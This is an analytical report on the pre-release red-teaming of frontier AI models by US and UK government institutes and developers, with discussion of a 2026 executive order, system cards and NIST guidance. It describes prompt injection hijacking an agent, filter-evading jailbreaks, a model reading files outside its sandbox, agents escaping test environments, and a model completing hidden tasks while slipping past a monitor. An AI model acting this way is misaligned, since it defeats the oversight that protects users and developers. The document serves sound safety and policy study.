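OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's testing of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Early access helped CAISI staff understand how the system worked. They later attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

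CAISI's testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections. They then combined the flaws with a prompt injection that hijacked the agent, and the full attack succeeded about half the time. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

CAISI had people who understood software security and people who understood language models. A security specialist who knew little about language models might have rated the two flaws as minor, and a specialist in jailbreaks might never have found them. OpenAI fixed the two software flaws impressively quickly, but probably not the agent's general weakness to prompt injection. CAISI also seems to have found the flaws only after customers had started using the product.

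### Months of attacks on biological safeguards

UK AISI's work for OpenAI lasted much longer. From May 2025, its testers looked for universal jailbreaks against the safeguards that stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological harm. They continued through the releases of the agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

OpenAI gave the government testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and its internal rules on biological misuse. They could also read the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations to see why an attack had failed. OpenAI switched off some safeguards so that the testers could attack the others separately, and it stopped its system from banning their accounts.

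The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack again. This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, some to change how it enforced its policies, and others to train its filters further. The testers also found configuration faults in the product that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation.

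By the end, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI argues that a real attacker would probably get banned before finishing. This is plausible for someone with one account, but a patient group could spread its attempts over many accounts.

Both institutes also attacked several versions of Anthropic's filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release and kept testing afterwards, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Anthropic gave them models with protections ranging from none to the full set, along with design documents and a list of known weaknesses.

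The testers could also see the filters' scores. A tester who sees the score fall after rewording a prompt knows that the change helped, even if the filter still blocks the prompt, and can try more changes like it.

The testers found that misleading notes in a conversation could make early filters overlook harmful content. Attackers could also get harmful requests through by encoding them or breaking them into pieces that looked harmless. The government teams also built an automated system that started with a fairly weak jailbreak and improved it until it became universal.

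Anthropic patched the weakness to misleading notes, but one universal jailbreak disguised harmful exchanges so well that the company restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. Anthropic doesn't specify the new design. It later switched to a filter that reads the question and answer together, which addressed a similar problem and may have been part of the restructuring.

These accounts are good evidence that government testers found real faults and that the companies repaired many of them, but weaker evidence of how safe the products became, because neither includes attack success rates from before and after the repairs. Both accounts come from the companies under test. When they appeared, NIST and the AI Security Institute each sent readers to the companies' websites for details.

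### The June 2026 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up two things.

One was a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross it after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

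The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together. The partners might include companies that run critical infrastructure, which could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their systems before criminals get a similar model.

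The 30 days are counted back from a model's early release to selected organizations, not from its public release. If a developer plans to give a model to several banks on October 1 and to everyone else on November 1, the government could have it from September 1. The order sets no minimum length for the review and no minimum gap between the review and the public release.

A May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version also added the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes NIST and CAISI, to the list of officials to consult.

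This assessment is narrower than the work of 2025. It measures how capable a model is in cybersecurity, but the order doesn't ask anyone to attack the model's safeguards. A model could therefore fall on either side of the threshold regardless of how well protected it is. The assessment also leaves out biology and chemistry, though CAISSI still has some work in those fields. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company Scale, through a partnership with the centre, published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry.

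CAISI worked on Anthropic's filters in 2025. The law firm Ropes & Gray overlooks this work in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) when it calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing advanced models before deployment. The firm is right, though, that the order set up a more permanent system, even if developers can decline to use it.

### Has the government published the framework?

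A White House official said that the framework was ready by its August deadline and that talks on the next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). At the time, the White House did not disclose the document, the measurements it would use or when companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

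CBS News (2026) reported on September 10 that the White House still hadn't released it. Five weeks later, CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) reported that the administration had agreed on a testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, which it didn't name, but had not made the agreement public. Without the text or a list of participants, outsiders can't tell what each company has promised, or whether a developer that launches a model without a review has broken a promise.

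In September, President Trump also asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" as part of a voluntary safety pact. By November 8 the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### One agency sets the standard and applies it

The main criticism of the order concerns the role of the NSA's director, who helps write the test and set the threshold, then decides which models have crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this concentrates authority and leaves no outsider to catch mistakes.

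The NSA could set the threshold too high or too low. If it is too high, a model that can carry out serious attacks never gets the label, and its developer has no reason to offer it for review. If it is too low, developers and government staff spend weeks on models that pose little danger. Independent researchers can't check for either mistake because both the test and the results are secret.

The order requires the NSA's director to consult other officials, and CISA's technical staff might notice an error. But they all work for the same administration, and the director can overrule them.

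The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres already have secure buildings and experience with classified work, and they don't take money from the developers they would be assessing. The government would still make the final decision. This would be an improvement, though perhaps not a fully independent check, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors.

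It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Early access to a powerful model is valuable, and a company that doesn't get it currently has no public rule to appeal to.

The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret. If they leaked, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, making the scores much less reliable. The questions might also reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about in foreign or American systems. But the government could publish the list of participating companies, the general rules and the criteria for partners without revealing any of the questions.

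### How voluntary is it?

The order's stated reason for voluntary terms is to avoid "overly burdensome regulation" that would stifle innovation. Voluntary terms may also get testers more access. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers unreleased safeguards, internal documents and frequent access to their engineers without a legal duty to do so. A company that has to let inspectors in might give them only what the law requires, and its lawyers might want to approve every document first.

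The UK's AI Security Institute also works with developers by consent. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute says it isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers. It hopes to work with them to develop good practices that could later become formal standards.

Developers can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service lists this among the gaps the order may leave, along with criteria that cover too few models and reviews too short to find the risks. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about many models in one place would make the government's systems an attractive target.

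In practice, a company may feel it has little choice about a voluntary review if it knows the government could make it suspend access to a model. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to do this with a model that had advanced cyber capabilities. This pressure might get the government more models to test, but it also weakens the argument that voluntary terms build trust.

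### The dispute over British access

Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving it to UK AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that people in Britain began to fear that only the US government would review the most advanced models.

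The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners got access. The request became public two days after the companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links these models to the dispute.

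The official's reason makes some sense. If a model can find serious flaws in software that American hospitals and banks use, every extra organisation that holds it adds some risk of a leak. But UK AISI had spent months finding faults in these companies' safeguards, and excluding the institute before launch meant testing without one of the few teams with that experience.

The administration had dropped the request by October 11, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. American developers can therefore once again share models with the British institute before release. Sharing is still voluntary, and the episode showed how quickly a government tester can lose access that developers aren't required to give.

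### CAISSI's resources and independence

CAISSI has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. A new director appointed in April 2026 lost the job within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. ABC News reports that the centre has also stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why its reports on AI systems had stopped.

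Reuters reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, ABC News reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

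Critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. A well-funded team that can't publish might still get faults fixed privately, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent, but the public would have to trust the team's judgment that a model was safe.

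Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, want the centre to have more staff and a larger role. After AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into real organisations, the senators asked in a letter of October 13 for federal testing at CAISSI, the national laboratories and the Department of Energy. CyberScoop reports that they also want universities and independent research groups to take part, because AI companies and the auditors they select do almost all the testing.

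OpenAI also wants the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems, and it supports a stronger centre. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that no state can fully match the expertise, resources and access this work needs. The company has a commercial interest in this, since it would prefer one national set of rules to a different set in each state. But it is probably right about the expertise. Few state governments could assemble a team like the one that broke into ChatGPT Agent, and none could easily give its testers access to nuclear secrets.

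## What a 2026 system card tells the reader about red-teaming

The US government publishes little about its tests, so outsiders who want to know how testers attacked a model before release mostly have to read the developer's system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on September 1 and is more than 200 pages long. Its red-teaming results are scattered among ordinary benchmarks. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, but it also gave outside testers various versions of the model and used their results when deciding whether to launch.

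### Which version did the testers attack?

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has filters that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser filters, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it. For some tests Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards.

If the helpful-only version tries to help design a virus and fails, the model may lack the ability. That failure is more reassuring than a refusal from Fable, because a jailbreak can't give a model an ability it lacks.

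The card is inconsistent about which version the testers used. In its summary of the findings on biology and autonomy, Anthropic says it ran all the evaluations on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it says it used several snapshots, and that the biology red-teamers generally had an earlier, helpful-only one. The more detailed account is presumably right. Anthropic also describes Mythos as having "no safeguards" in one place and "more permissive safeguards" in another.

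### Experts plan a biological attack

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. Anthropic already treated its recent models as CB-1 and protected them accordingly, so the main decision for Mythos 5.1 was whether it reached CB-2.

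Specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence worked with the model on scenarios for catastrophic attacks, then rated its help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant nothing useful beyond a textbook or a simple web search, a 2 meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time, a 3 was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 meant insights that few experts could provide. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4.

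Anthropic reports the wide gap between the three chemists' ratings but doesn't explain it. The third chemist may have picked a harder scenario, asked worse questions or noticed errors that the other two missed. In the last case, the high ratings are less reliable than they look.

A separate exercise with the Frontier Design Group had the defensive goal of protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Five biologists with doctorates worked in five teams with experts in language models, and they had 16 hours. Two teams included plant disease specialists, and the other three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

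Anthropic and the Frontier Design Group concluded that the model largely made up for the generalists' lack of expertise in this scenario. That is a strong conclusion to draw from five teams, since one unusually good microbiologist could account for the top generalist score. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but no team tried it that way, so the exercise did not test their view.

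Anthropic also had its own science fellows try to design a new or enhanced agent capable of mass harm. The model contributed a lot to the designs, but reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible. Across the exercises, the model's plans were optimistic, it sometimes got scale wrong by a factor of ten or more, and some of its dose figures turned out to be guesses. People who knew enough to challenge it caught more of these mistakes.

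These weaknesses are Anthropic's main reason for keeping the model below CB-2. The reasoning is sensible, because a team would still need a world-leading expert to check the model's work. However, Anthropic notes that the weaknesses may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version that the red-teamers used. If so, the final model makes fewer such mistakes, and the exercises somewhat understated how much it could help. Anthropic did see some of the same problems in Mythos 5.1 itself.

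The automated biology tests have clearer points of comparison. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On a test of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221. Differences of a few hundredths between models mean very little, because Anthropic's recent update to this test reversed the order of two older models. Claude Opus 5 led Claude Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version and trailed it by 0.55 to 0.59 on the new one.

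Anthropic plans to drop a third test, which measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past screening by companies that make DNA. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only 1 of 10 viruses. But Anthropic has little confidence in this result, because the automatic grading can pass designs that wouldn't produce a working virus and reject some that might.

### The next card, ten weeks later

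Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews their system card and quotes its account of two biology exercises, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare earths. Each had 16 participants, and 13 in the virus exercise and 14 in the rare earths exercise thought they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that people without Mythos 5.2 would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, compared with 8.4 days in the same kind of estimate for Claude Opus 5.5. Still, no plan has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

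Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but wants to know what higher estimate would have crossed the threshold. That cutoff is probably the most important thing missing from Anthropic's account. If the estimate rises to 30 days for the next model, readers won't know whether Anthropic should treat that as dangerous.

The 5.2 card has a section on testing by UK AISI, which Anthropic had bypassed when it released Mythos 5.1.

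### METR's ten days

Anthropic let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examine how far Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research before the model was released. This was a test of ability more than red-teaming, but Anthropic printed METR's statement in the card, making it the card's clearest example of an outside tester reporting in its own words.

METR had access for 10 business days, through an API that showed the model's reasoning. It ran the model on three tasks: open-ended research, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and judging conceptual arguments. The model did especially well in the training contest, though METR thought Anthropic might have trained it on similar tasks. It was still below expert level in the other two, which need more judgement. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting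 several weeks, but would noticeably speed up researchers.

METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, along with its own knowledge of earlier models. The three tasks only supplemented this evidence. METR also used a source it couldn't disclose. It can't easily detect mistakes in scores that Anthropic produced, and it said it wasn't verifying whether the model complied with Anthropic's thresholds.

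METR's conclusion may still be right. To Anthropic's credit, the statement includes METR's suspicion that Anthropic's staff had overestimated how much an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had increased their productivity. But the statement gives no scores for the three tasks. It also gives no dates for the testing, so a reader can't tell how long Anthropic had to act on the findings before launch.

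### Filters, jailbreaks and hidden tasks

Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters follow the two-stage design that Anthropic had already tested against paid attackers. To train the filters, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it feared most, and then repeatedly added new attacks from automated red-teamers. When the filters flag a request, most interfaces pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

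The filters fired consistently on all the cybersecurity tests, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 does. It published no separate scores for Fable on the tests of cyber ability. The conclusion holds only as long as the filters work. A standard test of hacking ability usually doesn't disguise its subject, but an attacker would, and anyone who got past the filters would have the stronger model's help.

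Anthropic found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. This does not rule out less serious ones, and Anthropic describes jailbreaking the model as "extremely difficult, though not impossible". Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, although the safety instructions on its own website, claude.ai, made such answers less frequent. An outside testing partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox (the closed test environment) to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

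The card is most useful where it includes enough detail for readers to disagree with Anthropic. LinuxArena tests whether a model can complete a hidden task while another model monitors it. Mythos 5.1 escaped notice 22 per cent of the time with extended reasoning off and 13.9 per cent with it on. Mythos Preview escaped notice 15 per cent of the time in both settings, against the weaker monitor Anthropic used at the time. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly more capable of undermining current oversight than Mythos Preview. That seems fair for the results with reasoning on, but with reasoning off Mythos 5.1 succeeded almost 50 per cent more often than Mythos Preview, despite facing a stronger monitor.

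### Measuring the card against STREAM

In 2024, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues found gaps in companies' public accounts of red-teaming. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, still found little consistency in the details that developers gave about tests for dangerous abilities. After consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, they proposed a checklist for reporting such tests.

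The checklist has six parts: the threat, how the test was built and graded, how testers got the model to perform, the results, a human comparison, and the interpretation. Some items are simple, such as the number of questions, but others are more demanding. For instance, a developer should state what result would have proved its conclusion wrong, whether it wrote this down beforehand, and how long people had to interpret the results before deployment.

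Small omissions can change how a reader interprets a score. McCaslin and colleagues cite a laboratory-protocol test that OpenAI changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions for its o3 model. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but a reader who didn't know about it could easily compare the new score with old ones as if the test were the same. McCaslin and colleagues also warn about developers who report only results with safeguards switched on.

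STREAM covers chemical and biological benchmarks, not red-teaming, but McCaslin and colleagues think many of the same considerations apply to both. The table shows how well Anthropic's account of the human-run biology exercises for Mythos 5.1 meets some of STREAM's items.

| Item | What Anthropic reports |
|---|---|
| Threat | Clear definitions of CB-1 and CB-2 |
| Result that would settle the question | A rating scale, but no stated score that would mean the model had reached CB-2 |
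| Sample task and answer | A short description of the crop exercise; no sample answers |
| Version and safeguards | An earlier helpful-only snapshot, contradicted by a sentence in the summary |
| How testers used the model | With extended reasoning, web search and research tools; 16 hours for the crop exercise, but no hours for the expert panels |
| Graders | Independent experts for the crop exercise; no measure of how often they agreed |
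| Human comparison | No group working without the model |
| Disagreements | One chemist's rating of 0, without an explanation |

The card's result is mixed, but much better than that of a card reporting only that experts had found no serious problem. The missing hours matter a lot because a rating of 2 after an afternoon suggests that the model might have reached 3 with more practice, while the same rating after a month would be much stronger evidence of a limit. Anthropic's automated tests do better on the checklist because they have fixed scores, and several have human baselines.

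McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a well-reported test can still be a bad one. A developer could describe a useless benchmark perfectly and satisfy most of the checklist, but readers would then have a chance of noticing that it was useless. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the checklist with three model reports from spring 2025, partly to find out which recommendations developers might struggle to follow.

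### Reasons to leave things out

The best reason to withhold detail is that some of it is dangerous, such as the most feasible attack plan that a virologist produced with Mythos 5.1. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give such details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Readers still couldn't repeat the test, but someone with no commercial interest in the model would have checked it.

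Developers also have trade secrets. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers all its models, has a section on what Anthropic redacted, including many of its early indicators of how much AI is speeding up its own research. The secrecy is understandable because a competitor could learn a lot from these figures, but the figures are also evidence for one of Anthropic's most important safety judgements. An independent reviewer could help here too.

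These two reasons don't explain every omission. A terrorist or a competitor probably wouldn't benefit from knowing how many hours the biologists spent, or why a chemist gave the model a score of 0.

The last reason is that a written finding can become evidence in court against the company that wrote it. Suppose the company with the medicines chatbot had released it for children's doses while the pharmacist's finding was still open, and a child had taken 2.2 times the correct dose. The child's family would want to use the pharmacist's record in court. Some lawyers therefore advise companies to have counsel commission red-teaming, in the hope that attorney–client privilege will keep the reports confidential.

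In the United States, privilege generally protects communications made to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts, so a company can't make a known fault privileged by telling a lawyer about it. But staff who worry about preserving privilege may write less down and show it to fewer people, and the engineer who has to fix the dose needs the full record. Legal exposure is also the weakest of the three reasons from the public's point of view, because a finding is most damaging in court when the company knew about a serious fault and released the product anyway.

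### Flaws that outsiders find

A system card describes the testing that a developer arranged or chose to include. People with no contract with the developer also find faults, often after release, and they may not know whom to tell or whether the developer will ban their accounts for looking. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) addresses these problems and borrows heavily from computer security.

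They propose a standard flaw report that would record the version of the system, what went wrong, how to reproduce it, which policy it appears to violate, how severe and common it is, and whom it could affect. The report resembles a product team's internal record of a finding, but an outsider could fill it in and send it to more than one company. If the medicines chatbot ran on another developer's language model, the pharmacist's report should reach both developers, and possibly other companies that had built health products on the same model.

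Longpre and colleagues also want developers to run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, with a legal safe harbour for researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules. The safe harbour matters because the usual terms of service can forbid behaviour that red-teaming requires. For example, a researcher who asks a chatbot for bomb-making instructions to test whether it refuses looks much like a user who intends to build a bomb. Finally, they propose shared infrastructure for passing reports to everyone a flaw might affect.

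A safe harbour needs limits because an attacker could claim to be a researcher, or a researcher could publish a dangerous jailbreak before anyone had fixed it. Rules on what testers may do with other people's data, and when they may publish, would address some of these risks. The developer would still have to judge who was acting in good faith, which is uncomfortable when the researcher's findings have just embarrassed the company.

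Anthropic has put parts of these ideas into practice. It lists a bug bounty among its protections against biological and chemical misuse, and its draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks gives outsiders a common way to describe severity. But these measures focus on attempts to get past safeguards against catastrophic misuse. If a pharmacist found that a chatbot confused pounds with kilograms, her finding would not be a jailbreak, and a programme that paid only for jailbreaks would have no obvious way to handle her report.

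## NIST guidance: from the 2023 framework to the 2026 draft revision

NIST is the main American source of advice on organising red-teaming. It published a general framework for managing AI risks in January 2023 and a longer supplement on generative AI in July 2024. Both are voluntary, and NIST is now revising the framework.

### The four functions

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) applies to any kind of AI system. It treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do, and divides risk management into four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

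Under Govern, an organisation decides who is responsible for AI risks and how much risk it will accept. Under Map, it works out what a particular system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm. Under Measure, it tests the system. Under Manage, it decides what to do about the results, including whether to release the system. NIST expects most organisations to start with Govern and then Map, but it allows other orders and wants organisations to repeat the functions as the system changes.

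The four functions contain 72 subcategories, each describing a result the organisation should reach. None of them mentions red-teaming. The closest is probably Measure 2.7, under which the organisation evaluates and documents a system's security and resilience. Measure 1.3 calls for regular assessments by independent outsiders or by staff who weren't front-line developers. A company could satisfy both with a benchmark and a penetration test run by another department, without anyone trying to get the model to say something harmful.

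NIST is more direct in its Playbook, an online companion to the framework. Under Measure 2.7, which myctrl.tools reproduces, NIST suggests using red-team exercises to test a system under adversarial or stress conditions. It also suggests tracking "time-to-bypass", presumably how long an attacker takes to get past the safeguards.

NIST leaves each organisation to choose its own risk tolerance and, except in extreme cases, to decide which risks are unacceptable. If a system's risks are unacceptable, for instance because it is already causing severe harm, NIST advises that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks.

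### Eleven actions out of 212

President Biden's 2023 order was supposed to produce firmer guidance. It called on NIST to develop "rigorous standards for extensive red-team testing", a phrase Carnegie Mellon University quoted in its advice to NIST on the task.

Nine months later NIST published AI 600-1, the Generative AI Profile. A profile applies the general framework to a particular technology or setting. This one describes 12 risks and lists 212 suggested actions, each with a code that shows which part of the framework it falls under. MS-2.7-007, for example, is the seventh action under Measure 2.7. Eleven of the actions mention red-teaming.

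| Code | What NIST suggests |
|---|---|
| GV-3.2-002 | Consider adjusting who does the testing and red-teaming at each stage of a large or complex system's life |
| GV-4.1-002 | Set policies for measuring risk in the context of use, with exercises such as red-teaming or independent outside evaluations |
| MP-5.1-005 | Use adversarial role-play, red-teaming or chaos testing (deliberately disrupting a system) to find unforeseen failures |
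| MS-1.1-006 | Get feedback from affected communities, through red-teaming or other structured methods |
| MS-1.1-008 | Define the uses and harms for which exercises like red-teaming would help most |
| MS-1.3-002 | Run red-teaming or other evaluations in consultation with people who know the setting or represent its population |
| MS-2.7-007 | Red-team the system's security, including prompt injection, data poisoning and help with attacks on other systems |
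| MS-2.8-002 | Document the instructions given to red-teamers |
| MS-2.10-001 | Red-team for leaks of training data and of personal, confidential or copyrighted information |
| MS-2.11-002 | Measure bias, partly by red-teaming with prompts that change one detail or give little context |
| MG-1.3-002 | Monitor whether risk controls work, for example through red-teaming or field testing |

Seven of the eleven actions fall under Measure, and most offer red-teaming as one option among several. The actions on security and privacy are the most specific. The one on bias is also practical. For example, a tester might ask an image generator for "a leader" without further description and count how often it draws a man.

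MS-2.8-002 matters because testers' instructions affect results, as the experiment with 45 versions of them suggested. A reader who hasn't seen the instructions can't interpret a low success rate.

Some of NIST's advice is useful for red teams even though it doesn't mention them. In MS-2.7-006, NIST suggests measuring how often the organisation carries out recommendations from security checks and incidents. A company that did this would soon notice if nobody was acting on its red team's findings. NIST also suggests protecting whistleblowers who reasonably believe that the organisation is breaking the law or endangering the public.

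The profile is still far from a rigorous standard, since it sets no minimum number of testers, hours or attempts, and no pass mark. This is partly because NIST considered the science of AI measurement and safety generally immature, and any fixed number would have suited some systems badly. But NIST could have suggested that companies record hours and attempts without setting a minimum, which might have prompted Anthropic to report the hours for its expert panels.

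NIST labels each action with the risks it addresses. One of these risks is "confabulation", false content that a system presents with confidence, such as the medicines chatbot's wrong dose. None of the eleven red-teaming actions has that label, which is odd because NIST's own definition of red-teaming includes looking for inaccurate outputs. A company that searched the profile for advice on confabulation would find suggestions about release thresholds, checking citations and testing in realistic conditions, but nothing about red-teaming.

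This may just be careless labelling. The red-teaming action on privacy, for instance, doesn't have the "Data Privacy" label. But a compliance officer might well use the labels to decide which actions to read.

### What NIST thinks tests can miss

An appendix to the profile, based on discussions in a public working group, covers testing before release. In it, NIST warns that current methods may be inadequate, that organisations may apply them unsystematically, and that the tests may not match how people will use the system.

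One of its examples is exams written for people. A chatbot could pass a pharmacist's licensing exam and still confuse pounds with kilograms, because the exam's writers assumed that anyone taking it could read units. NIST also notes that jailbreaking tests may not systematically assess whether a system is reliable. The pharmacist found the medicines chatbot's most dangerous fault, for example, by asking an ordinary question, and a tester who spent a month on jailbreaks could have missed it.

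The appendix lists four kinds of red team: members of the public, experts, a combination of the two, and people working with AI. For the medicines chatbot, parents could write the questions and pharmacists could correct or extend them. A language model could then produce thousands of variations in wording, weight and unit.

According to NIST, the quality of the results depends on the testers' background and expertise. It wants red teams to know the subject and understand the society in which people will use the system, and recommends a mix of disciplines and demographic groups. Besides being fairer, a varied team may find errors sooner. The chatbot's error with stones turned up only on the retest, but a tester who had grown up in Britain might have tried stones on the first day.

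NIST also warns that organisations should analyse red-teaming results further before using them to make decisions or change policies. It doesn't explain what the analysis should involve, but the pharmacist's result of 7 wrong doses in 20 tries shows why it is necessary. With so few tries, the true failure rate for that question could be from about 15 to 59 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

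The company also needs to know how often the question comes up. Suppose one question in 50 is about a child whose weight the parent gives in pounds. If the chatbot gets 35 per cent of those answers wrong, the error affects 0.7 per cent of all its answers, or 70 in every 10,000. A manager needs both percentages, because 35 per cent alone could make the product look useless and 0.7 per cent alone could make it look nearly ready. Neither figure measures how badly a wrong dose could harm a child.

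### The medicines chatbot, from policy to release

The table applies the four functions to the invented company, using actions from the profile. NIST usually doesn't specify what form the documents should take, so the ones listed are only examples.

| Function | Action | What the company does | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | GV-1.3-002 | Sets a minimum standard for release: wrong doses in fewer than 0.5 per cent of answers, with 95 per cent confidence | Release policy |
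| Govern | GV-1.3-007 | Plans how to halt the project if the risk is unacceptable | Stop plan |
| Map | MP-1.1-003 | Lists foreseeable uses and misuses, including the tired parent and the poisoner | Risk measurement plan |
| Map | MP-2.3-005 | Schedules regular adversarial testing | Test plan |
| Measure | MS-1.3-003 | Checks that the pharmacist didn't help develop the same model | List of testers and their roles |
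| Measure | MS-2.8-002 | Keeps the instructions she received | Testers' brief |
| Measure | MS-2.3-003 | Sends the results to the person who can approve the release | Test report |
| Manage | MG-3.2-005 | Adds a filter that blocks false or harmful answers | Change record |
| Manage | MG-1.3-001 | Decides on a staged release, for adults only, and writes down the reasons | Release decision |
| Manage | MG-1.3-002 | Red-teams the repaired system to see whether the controls still work | Retest log |

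The company's release policy set a limit of 0.5 per cent on the failure rate. By the 3/n rule, the company needs about 600 clean tries to show that the rate is probably below that limit, so the 200 after the first repair were too few. The chatbot would therefore have failed the standard even if nobody had thought of stones. If the company had set no standard beforehand, those 200 clean tries would have looked like complete success.

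Releasing the chatbot for adults only is a reasonable way to avoid the risk, but only if the chatbot declines to answer questions about children. This gives the red team a new restriction to test. A parent who asks about "someone who weighs 40 pounds" could get a child's dose without mentioning a child or trying to get around the rule.

NIST also suggests, in MS-4.2-005, that organisations verify and document how the results of red-teaming and similar exercises informed the decision to release. For the chatbot, this could be a short note linking each open finding to that decision. The note is worth insisting on because it would be hard to write if the company had ignored the findings.

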